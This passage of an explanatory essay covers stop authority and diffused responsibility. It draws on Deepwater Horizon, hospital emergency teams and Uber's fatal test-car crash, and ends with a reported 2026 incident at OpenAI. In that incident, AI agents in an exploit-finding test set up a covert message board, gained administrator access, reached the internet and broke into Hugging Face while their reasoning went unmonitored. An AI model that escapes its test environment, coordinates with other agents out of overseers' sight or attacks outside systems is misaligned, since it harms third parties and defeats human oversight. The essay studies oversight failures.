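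Men on Piper also waited for orders that never came. Many gathered in the accommodation block, as they had been trained to do, and 81 died there. No lifeboat got away. The survivors reached the sea on their own, some by climbing down knotted ropes and others by jumping, a few from more than 50 metres up.

### Asking permission to disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

One manager could have given the order on Claymore, but it was unclear which of two people could give it on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the well, the first explosion shook the rig at about 21:49, and eleven men died.

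The rig had an emergency disconnect system for this situation. Pressing a button was supposed to make the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, cut the drill pipe and seal the well, and then release the rig so it could move away. The US Coast Guard's investigation found that the installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency. Both were therefore in charge if an emergency happened while the rig was attached. The Coast Guard traced this arrangement to a clerical error in the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig.

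The Coast Guard and a commission appointed by President Obama reconstructed what happened on the bridge from survivors' testimony. The subsea supervisor, who looked after the blowout preventer, arrived and said he was going to disconnect. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The chief engineer asked whether they could disconnect, and a senior Transocean manager visiting the rig agreed. Somebody then shouted that they needed the installation manager's approval. The installation manager had been in the shower when the rig exploded, and he reached the bridge dazed and barely able to see. He told them to go ahead. Witnesses disagreed about the exact order of these exchanges.

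The supervisor pressed the button at about 21:56, seven minutes after the first explosion. He spent some of that time getting to the bridge through wreckage and darkness, so divided command can explain only part of the delay. The Coast Guard concluded that the confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect. It also found that command had not passed promptly from the installation manager to the captain, who asked the manager for permission to disconnect even though the emergency should have put the captain in charge.

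By then, four people had proposed or supported a disconnect. The men on the bridge were looking for the person with the authority to approve it, not leaving the job to somebody else. *The Wall Street Journal* reported a similar moment, when a junior officer on the bridge noticed that nobody had sent a distress call and sent one herself. By her account, the captain objected that he had not authorized her to do that.

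After the supervisor pressed the button, the chief engineer asked him to confirm that the rig had disconnected, and he said it had. The lights on the control panel had changed as they should, but the rig was still attached to the well.

### Whether an earlier disconnect would have helped

Once the rig had exploded, disconnecting a few minutes sooner would probably not have helped. Investigators think the explosions damaged the cables that carried commands to the blowout preventer, in which case the button would have been useless from about 21:49.

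Drilling mud began to gush onto the rig floor a few minutes after 21:40, and the drill crew responded by closing other parts of the blowout preventer. Pressing the disconnect button then, before the explosion, might have cut off the flow from the well. But some gas had already passed the seabed valves and was rising through the pipe towards the rig, so an explosion might have followed anyway. The blades also might not have sealed the well, because they failed to do so later, after the drill pipe had bent out of position.

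The crew had another chance when the gas alarms sounded shortly before the explosion. According to Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3*, a commentary on an official investigation, none of the detectors automatically shut anything down. Staff had bypassed many alarms to avoid waking sleeping colleagues, and the control room staff had no proper instructions for responding to an alarm. The Coast Guard thought shutting down the engines at once might have avoided or delayed the explosions near them. But the engines also held the rig in place above the well, so an officer without proper instructions would have had only a minute or two to choose between two dangers.

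### Giving every worker the right to stop

Companies commonly respond to such accidents by giving everyone stop authority, the recognised right to halt an operation without asking permission. This any-one-can-act rule is meant to deal with both delays described above, because a worker who sees danger doesn't need to find the right manager or wait for instructions.

On the Deepwater Horizon, both BP and Transocean told workers that anybody could stop a job they thought unsafe. But the federal offshore regulator found that the crew's failure to stop work after several hazards and warnings contributed to the blowout. Earlier that evening, for instance, a pressure test had indicated that the well was not sealed. The people in charge convinced themselves that the result had a harmless explanation, and their authority to stop work was little help because they believed the test had gone well.

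Fear may also have played a part. The presidential commission described a survey of the rig's safety culture from March 2010, the month before the accident. The reviewers thought the rig was relatively strong in many respects, but 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

Since 2013, US regulations have required offshore operators to give everyone on board the authority to stop work. A worker who sees an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm may order the work to stop. The person in charge of that work must then make sure it stops safely and in an orderly way. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger has passed. Nobody may punish the worker for stopping the work. The operator must explain the policy to new arrivals and review it at safety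 meetings.

The regulations also require operators to establish who holds ultimate work authority at any time, so that workers don't have to figure this out during a fire, as the crew of the Deepwater Horizon did. Anyone can stop a job, but only the person in charge can restart it, so a worker who stops one doesn't control how long it stays stopped. This may reassure workers or put them off, depending on how the person in charge treats false alarms.

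Toyota made false alarms less disruptive on its assembly lines. A worker who pulls a cord summons a team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If they solve the problem before then, the line doesn't stop. Pulling the cord is therefore more like asking for help than shutting down a factory, so a worker who is only half sure that something is wrong can pull it without feeling foolish. A drilling crew can't always use this arrangement, because gas can keep rising in the well while they wait for a team leader.

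### How often workers use it

Companies have difficulty measuring how often workers use stop authority when they should, because they can count the jobs that workers stop but seldom know how many dangerous jobs nobody stopped. A low count might mean that the work is safe or that workers are afraid to stop it, and a high count might include many trivial stops by workers trying to please a safety manager.

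The RAD Group, a consultancy that trains oil industry workers, tried to avoid this problem by asking people what they did when they saw something unsafe. In the survey, which it described in 2011, more than 2,600 employees reported stepping in about two times in five. The most common reason for holding back was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry. Another was that they believed speaking up would make no difference. The figure is a rough guide at best, because people may misremember how often they intervened and the RAD Group sells training in how to do it. The reasons are believable, and they concern a colleague's reaction more than the formal right to stop work.

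Production demands also discourage workers from stopping. A study of Australian workers by Weber and colleagues (2018) took its title from the remark "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, question whether workers treat stopping as a separate decision. Someone who is uneasy about a job may slow down, fetch a different tool or change the order of the tasks. These adjustments don't appear in the company's count of stoppages. They may remove the danger, but they may also keep a job going that somebody should have stopped.

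None of this research compares workplaces that introduced stop authority with similar ones that did not. Studies in hospitals have made that comparison for a closely related right, the right to call for help.

### Emergency teams that anyone can call

A patient who suffers a cardiac arrest on an ordinary ward has often shown warning signs for hours, such as very fast breathing or low blood pressure. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed these signs told a junior doctor, who might examine the patient and then consult a more senior doctor. Each of them could decide to wait. Hospitals in Australia began introducing medical emergency teams in 1990, usually including a doctor and a nurse with intensive care skills. Any member of staff can call the team directly.

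The hospital sets numerical thresholds for calling, so staff don't have to rely on judgement alone. In the best-known version, they should call if the patient breathes fewer than 5 or more than 36 times a minute, has a pulse below 40 or above 140, or has a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 90. A threatened airway, a sudden loss of consciousness and repeated seizures are also reasons to call. Staff may also call if they are seriously worried about a patient who meets none of the other criteria.

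Calling the team should be easier than stopping a rig, because it takes a few minutes of several people's time and doesn't halt any work. If nurses hesitate to make the call, oil workers will probably hesitate more to stop work when doing so could cost their employer a lot of money.

### The MERIT trial

Hillman and colleagues published the largest test of these teams, the cluster-randomised MERIT trial, in *The Lancet* in 2005. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals without a medical emergency team either to introduce one (12 hospitals) or to carry on as before (11). The first group spent four months teaching staff when and how to call the team, and the researchers then compared the two groups for six months. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

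| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new teams | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an emergency team | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Main outcome | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |

The hospitals with the new teams made nearly three times as many calls, so staff used their new right to some extent. All the outcomes were slightly better in those hospitals, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

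One possible reason is that staff did not call often enough. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. This figure probably understates how often staff called for qualifying patients in general, because it leaves out those who avoided intensive care after the team treated them successfully.

To see how much this could matter, suppose every bad outcome has clear warning signs and the team prevents half of the bad outcomes among patients it sees in time. Bad outcomes then fall by 50% if staff call for all of these patients, but by only 15% if they call for 30% of them. The main outcome in MERIT was 9% lower in the hospitals with the new teams, and results varied so much between hospitals that the trial could easily have missed a true effect of that size.

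Low use is one of several possible explanations. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, perhaps because the comparison hospitals were improving too. Those hospitals had cardiac arrest teams, which staff sometimes called to patients who had not yet arrested. The main outcome may also have been a poor measure, because a team that responds well may send a patient to intensive care, which was counted as a failure in the trial. Finally, the teams may not help much.

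### Evidence since MERIT

Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the MERIT data in 2009, looking at early calls, those made before a patient had a cardiac arrest or died. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of calls that came early, hospitals had about two fewer cardiac arrests and one fewer unexpected death per 10,000 admissions. This fits the view that the teams work if staff use them, but hospitals whose staff call early may be better run in other ways.

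A meta-analysis by Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon (2015) combined 29 studies of hospital emergency teams. With a team, adults had about 35% fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care and about 13% fewer deaths in hospital. Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team, and hospital care was improving over the same years for other reasons. A Belgian trial by Haegdorens and colleagues (2018) introduced warning scores and emergency teams to hospitals in random order and found no significant reduction in cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths or unplanned intensive care admissions. A 2021 Cochrane review of controlled studies concluded, with low confidence, that such systems may make little or no difference to deaths.

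The teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests, since many hospitals had fewer arrests after introducing them. The evidence that they save lives overall is weaker, because it comes mostly from the studies least able to rule out other causes.

### Worried staff who still don't call

Shearer and colleagues (2012) studied a group of Australian hospitals where emergency teams were well established. Of the patients whose vital signs met the criteria for calling a team, 42% did not receive the response that the hospital's rules required. About 69% of the staff looking after those patients recognised that the criteria were met, and 76% said they were quite or very concerned.

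The researchers then interviewed 91 staff members about why they had not called. Some were confident they could handle the patient themselves or thought the situation was under control. Others followed the usual hierarchy. Similarly, nurses surveyed at a Melbourne teaching hospital by Jones and colleagues (2006) valued the emergency team, but 72% said they would call the doctor covering the ward first. Claymore's manager similarly followed the usual hierarchy when he telephoned Aberdeen.

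Consulting the ward doctor first can be reasonable, since the doctor may know the patient and be able to help at once. But it brings back the delay that the team is meant to remove, and if the doctor is busy or reassuring, the nurse has to go over the doctor's head to call the team. Although the rules let anyone call, in practice the only people who do may be those willing to risk annoying the doctor. An engineer on call for an AI agent could face the same problem, because a manager may be easy to reach but harder to contradict.

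Diffusion of responsibility could explain part of this behaviour, because a nurse who has told the doctor may feel that the patient is now the doctor's problem. The interviews can't show how much it explains. Nurses and doctors who were confident in their own ability did the opposite, holding on to responsibility when they should have shared it.

Some hospitals have stopped relying on ward staff to be the first to call for help. Escobar and colleagues (2020) evaluated a system in Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals in which software continually calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating. When the risk crossed a threshold, the software alerted specially trained nurses working remotely, who reviewed the record and telephoned the hospital's rapid response nurse, who went to see the patient. After adjustment for other differences, patients who triggered an alert were about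 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients in hospitals that had not yet introduced the system. The hospitals were not chosen at random. Better detection could also account for much of the benefit, because the software may have found patients whom nobody on the ward was worried about.

Everyone on the ward had as much right to call for help as the remote nurses did. Unlike the ward staff, though, the remote nurses were assigned to respond to each alert, had a set threshold for when to start, and did not work beside a ward doctor they might offend.

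## Uber's test car: from two operators to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The woman behind the wheel had as clear a duty as the remote nurses. Unlike the nurses, whom software alerted when they needed to act, she got no warning from the car until a fifth of a second before impact. She was alone because Uber had stopped sending a second person in its test cars about five months earlier.

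The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The agency looks for causes and does not decide who is legally at fault.

### What the second person did

Uber originally required two people in each car while the software was driving. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other, called the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual, such as an odd manoeuvre. Because they had different tasks, this was closer to a division of labour than human redundancy. The NTSB nevertheless thought that the tagger could have spotted a hazard, and that having a colleague in the car reminded the driver of her duties.

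In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made it simpler to tag unusual events, and it told the NTSB that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, take over in an emergency, and tag events on the tablet, which required her to look away from the road.

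Other design decisions made her attention more important. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. To avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber's software also waited one second before acting when an emergency required hard braking, without alerting the operator. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

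The Volvo's own automatic braking system might have protected Herzberg better than a second operator could. Volvo simulated the crash with the system switched on, using 20 versions of how she might have moved. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
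|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an imminent collision and held back the brakes | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
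| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

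According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. The operator had about one second, because she had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its records showed she had not touched it in the moments before the crash.

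The operator spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road without incident.

The NTSB called this a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Each uneventful lap gave her another reason to trust the car, but little evidence of how it would handle a pedestrian crossing in the dark. Someone who supervises an AI agent through hundreds of routine tasks may come to trust it in the same way.

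### Cameras that nobody watched

Uber could have caught the problem earlier, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. But when Uber removed the second operator from the car, it also removed the person most likely to notice phone use and make the kind of report that prompted supervisors to check the cameras.

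The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and failing to deal with their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber had grown complacent too, since it dropped the observer when testing seemed to be going well.

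When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The person in the passenger seat still tagged events, but now also had the explicit job of monitoring the road and the software as a backup. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept the Volvo's automatic braking on, lowered the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and let any employee request a halt to testing over a safety concern. Because Uber made all these changes at once, nobody could have determined from even a perfect safety record how much the second person contributed.

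### Would a second operator have helped?

If two people each looked away from the road 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The real benefit of the original arrangement would probably have been smaller, because the tagger had a laptop to look at. A tagger who saw Herzberg would also have had to warn the driver, who would have had to look up, understand and brake within a few seconds.

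A colleague might have helped more by making the driver put her phone away, since few people would stream a television show for 39 minutes beside somebody who could report them. This is only a plausible guess, because some of the 18 phone violations may date from the months when Uber still used two-person crews, and the NTSB does not say how many of the operators had a colleague beside them at the time.

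Diffusion of responsibility between people can't explain the operator's inattention, since nobody else was in the car to watch the road. If a clear, undivided duty were enough to keep people vigilant, she should have been more attentive than a member of a two-person crew. The sunbathers who agreed to watch a stranger's radio also had a clear duty, but only for a few minutes. Uber's operators had to stay alert for whole shifts while the software did nearly all the driving.

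She may also have treated the software as a partner that was already watching the road, while Uber's engineers relied on her to handle emergencies that the software couldn't. An AI company could create the same gap by setting its automated monitor to withhold uncertain alerts because a human is watching, while the human assumes the monitor will report anything serious.

The prospect of individual feedback reduced loafing in the Berlin experiments, and Uber could have used its recordings to give operators such feedback. Naming one person to watch an AI agent settles who must act in an emergency, but the company still has to check that this person is watching.

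### Who answered for the crash

Shortly after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. Polk (2019) wrote to the local prosecutor that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on the company's failings.

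Polk returned the case so the local office could consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of the crash video, which she thought probably did not accurately show what the driver "would or should have seen". The NTSB later confirmed that the video was misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her.

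Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to an Associated Press story carried by LAist. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported, and the plea agreement would reduce her conviction to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Her lawyers had argued that while the show played, she was looking at a messaging app that Uber employees used, according to Fox News. If so, she was still looking away from the road, but Uber would share more of the blame for the distraction.

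### Moral crumple zone or broken duty?

M. C. Elish applies her idea of the moral crumple zone to the crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that an operator who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but thinks these perceptions can influence official decisions.

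Elish expects this to happen most often right after a widely publicised accident. Within days of the Tempe crash, television stations were repeatedly showing footage of the operator looking down and then gasping, and news coverage soon began to treat her as the cause. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about those accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians escaped most of the blame.

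Elish's definition covers people who had limited control over the system that failed, but the Tempe operator had more control than the definition implies. She had a working brake, a clear view of the road and three weeks of training that covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber prohibited operators from using a phone while operating the car. Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and prohibited them from watching video. By contrast, the operators in Elish's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, made mistakes partly because their instruments gave misleading readings of the amount of cooling water.

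Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining how badly people supervise automation and then naming the operator as the cause. The objection has some merit, because Uber gave the operator a job that people are known to do poorly. But drifting attention doesn't make streaming a television show inevitable. The operator breached a duty, and Uber should have foreseen that some operators would, since it had already caught 18 using phones.

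The operator and Uber can both have failed, and dividing the blame between them is an instance of the problem of many hands. The crumple zone idea is most convincing as a criticism of how few consequences anyone else faced. Only the operator received a criminal sentence, although the managers who removed her colleague and left the recordings unwatched had also made the crash more likely. Poor management isn't necessarily a crime, so the decision not to charge Uber may have been legally correct, but it does not show that the company bore no responsibility.

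### Choice and the feeling of responsibility

An overseer's share of responsibility also depends on how much choice the system leaves them. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish arrangements in which a person merely monitors an AI system, takes a single action at the end, or works with it throughout. They argue that the law should treat these arrangements differently and avoid scapegoating people when an arrangement fails for reasons outside their control.

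In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting an overseer's options affects how responsible the overseer feels. Their 274 online participants each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In every video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI assistant left all six actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it left the correct action available. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

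| Actions available | Sense of responsibility for the crash | Accuracy and speed of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six, four or two | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |
| One | Significantly lower than in each of the other groups | Significantly more accurate and faster |

Participants with only one available action also felt they had less influence on the crash and understood it less. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the study's summary, neither did ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six available actions.

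The most helpful restriction therefore had a drawback, because participants made better decisions only when the assistant left them no real choice. They could still reject the one remaining action, but across all groups, participants rejected every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that doing nothing was not a meaningful choice because it could not rescue the drone. An AI company that asks a reviewer to approve or reject an agent's only proposed action may get quick decisions from someone who doesn't feel responsible for them.

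Participants with several options felt more responsible for the final crash than those with one, but by the logicians' test none of them was responsible, because nobody could have prevented it, whether they had one option or six. A company could exploit this by offering overseers useless choices, which would make them more willing to accept blame without giving them any more power to prevent harm. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

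The experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible also watch less closely. An alarm alerted participants when they needed to pay attention, whereas the Tempe operator had to notice the danger herself. The participants were also not trained overseers, and nothing real was at stake.

A company should hold an overseer responsible for an AI agent's actions only if it can show that the person could have seen the problem, had time to respond and had a control that would have worked. The Tempe operator met all three conditions, though only for a few seconds. A reviewer who sees just a one-line summary of an agent's plan and an "approve" button may not meet any of them.

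## OpenAI's agents in 2026: the warnings and the decision to stop

OpenAI's on-call staff had far more time to think than Uber's operator did. On 27 June 2026, a security alert led them to a test in which AI agents were using an internal software service to pass messages to one another and reach other parts of the network. The staff traced the activity to its source and advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, the platform for AI developers.

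The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment, without some of the safeguards on its public products, to see the models' full capabilities. Some of the agents found a way onto the internet, shared what they had learned and attacked outside systems, apparently because they expected to find the test's answers in them.

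### Four chances to stop

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company describes the agents' actions almost minute by minute but says much less about the people who could have stopped them.

| Date | What staff knew | What they decided | What OpenAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no decision | Which team it was, whom it told and whether it could stop the run |
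| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to the test and found the message board | Advised that the run did not have to stop | Their reasons, and who had the final say |
| 5 July | Responders looking into an outage found that someone had taken control of the service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July | Who approved the restart |
| 19 July | Responders traced another alert to the test | Began stopping the test runs | Who gave the order |

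OpenAI would probably have lost the least by acting in late May. In May and June, it was training the model that later led the attack, and the message board already existed while that training was under way. The company has since found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model. Stopping in May would have interrupted expensive work, but it might also have kept the model from learning to communicate this way.

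OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" on 27 June that a stop was not required. That word leaves unclear whether they could halt the test themselves and chose not to, or could only make a recommendation, in which case someone else made the decision or nobody did. They also did not have all the facts. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but OpenAI mentions staff finding evidence of this only in July.

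On 5 July the security team treated the problem as a break-in. It removed the exposed passwords, blocked the known route to greater access and told the service's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the service also happened to clear the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by early on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time the two companies compared notes. Diffusion of responsibility can't explain why the agents kept running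 during the attack, because there is no sign that anyone who could have stopped them knew about it.

Stopping the agents completely took much longer than giving the order. Staff began halting ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test the next day. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that staff had missed. An engineer who relied on the 23 July report would have believed the shutdown was complete six days before it was.

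### What outsiders have been able to check

METR and Redwood Research, two AI risk research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period begins on the day testing resumed and ends six days before the alert that led to the shutdown. It excludes the late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the security response of 5 July, so the public account of how OpenAI handled them comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

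OpenAI's two documents also differ in ways that affect who looks responsible. The company writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have". The blog post is more candid on that point, but while it mentions that a team saw something odd in May, it omits the 27 June alert, after which responders investigated the same kind of activity and advised against stopping.

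### Why nobody stopped the test sooner

On the published evidence, diffusion of responsibility explains little of the delay. The responders on 27 June took up the alert, found its cause and gave a recommendation, and a single responder with the same evidence might well have given the same one. The evidence does not show responders who thought the test should stop but left it to somebody else, as one would expect if responsibility had been diffused.

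Diffusion of responsibility is more plausible in late May. The team that saw the agent on the internet may have assumed that the people running the training, or the security staff, already knew. But they may instead have reported it and heard nothing back, or thought it was just a curiosity. Investigators could find out which by asking team members whom they told and what they expected that person to do.

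There is better evidence that information failed to reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not find the message board's existence or the significance of the agents' communication apparent. In its blog post, the company explains this by pointing to the internal team in May, which suggests that the knowledge was in another part of the company. But the responders of 27 June had found the board only eight days before the July response began. Either news of their discovery did not reach the leaders of the July response, or it reached them in a form that did not sound important. As before the Challenger launch, the people who approved the next step lacked a warning that others in the organisation had.

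Each warning may have looked minor to the people who saw it alone. Suppose staff think there is a 1% chance that a group of agents is seriously out of control, and each of three independent warnings is five times as likely to appear if the group is out of control as if it isn't. Someone who sees one warning should raise the estimate to about 5%, which might not seem enough to stop an important test. Someone who sees all three should raise it to about 56%. OpenAI's warnings came from related behaviour and were not fully independent, so combining them would have raised the estimate by less. But combining them would also have shown that the behaviour had lasted for more than a month and had continued after at least one investigation.

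Missing information is a weaker explanation for the advice of 27 June, because the responders already knew about the message board and the movement through the network. They seem to have misjudged how serious the activity was. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so the responders may have dismissed signs of a break-in as part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless that month. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the advice was careless or a reasonable guess that turned out badly.

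It was also unclear who should deal with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't always fit the company's usual categories of safety and security incidents, much as the radar crew over Iraq could not agree who was responsible for an unknown aircraft. A security engineer who discovers an intruder wants to know how it got in and how to keep it out. Asking why the agents broke in, and whether they will try again, is a job for a researcher who studies the model's behaviour. The July response dealt with the security questions. OpenAI does not say whether anyone asked the research questions before testing resumed, and the answers would have mattered more than the particular flaw the team repaired.

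Outsiders can't easily distinguish unclear ownership from diffusion of responsibility. Naming an owner would help with either problem, which may be why OpenAI now promises to do so.

### What two employees told executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw these emails, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who did not give their names, according to the version of the article in Business Standard (2026).

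The emails are consistent with OpenAI's statement about the leaders of the July response, which concerns a message board that they apparently didn't know about. The emails concerned a general lack of monitoring, which the executives did know about. But they make the company's ignorance harder to excuse. Nobody at OpenAI saw the attack on Hugging Face, partly because the company wasn't running its systems for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The two employees had identified a real gap in monitoring, although they are not known to have predicted the attack.

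The executives' reply is also poor evidence of diffusion. They weighed a concern against a release date and made a decision, so identifiable people were responsible for it, even if the public doesn't know who they were. In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, 杨 (2026) adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. This does not show that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or approved the restart in July. In the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responds that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

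Pressure to finish may also have influenced the staff on call, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Testing restarted two days after the July incident began, which is consistent with people being in a hurry or with their thinking they had fixed the problem. The emails show what executives said about deadlines, but not what a responder thought would happen to someone who halted a test on a Saturday in June.

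### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI announced new monitoring and a new rule for severe alerts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a week before the technical report. The technical report describes several more measures that were still in development.

| Change | What it mainly improves | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor all training and tests in which the more capable models use tools | Detection | Required |
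| Page the safety, security and research teams at any hour about the most severe alerts | Speed, and getting the same facts to several teams | In use |
| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Judgement under doubt, and shared responsibility | In use |
| End a test automatically if nobody answers the page | Shared responsibility | In development |
| Specify which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run | Shared responsibility | In development |
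| Build a tool that halts all tests of a given type across the company | Speed | In development |
| Pause some training for two weeks | Time to make repairs and extend monitoring | Completed |

The wider monitoring takes the most resources of the continuing measures. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company previously focused its monitoring on its coding agents and largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now monitors all training and tests with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, it monitors every use that involves tools.

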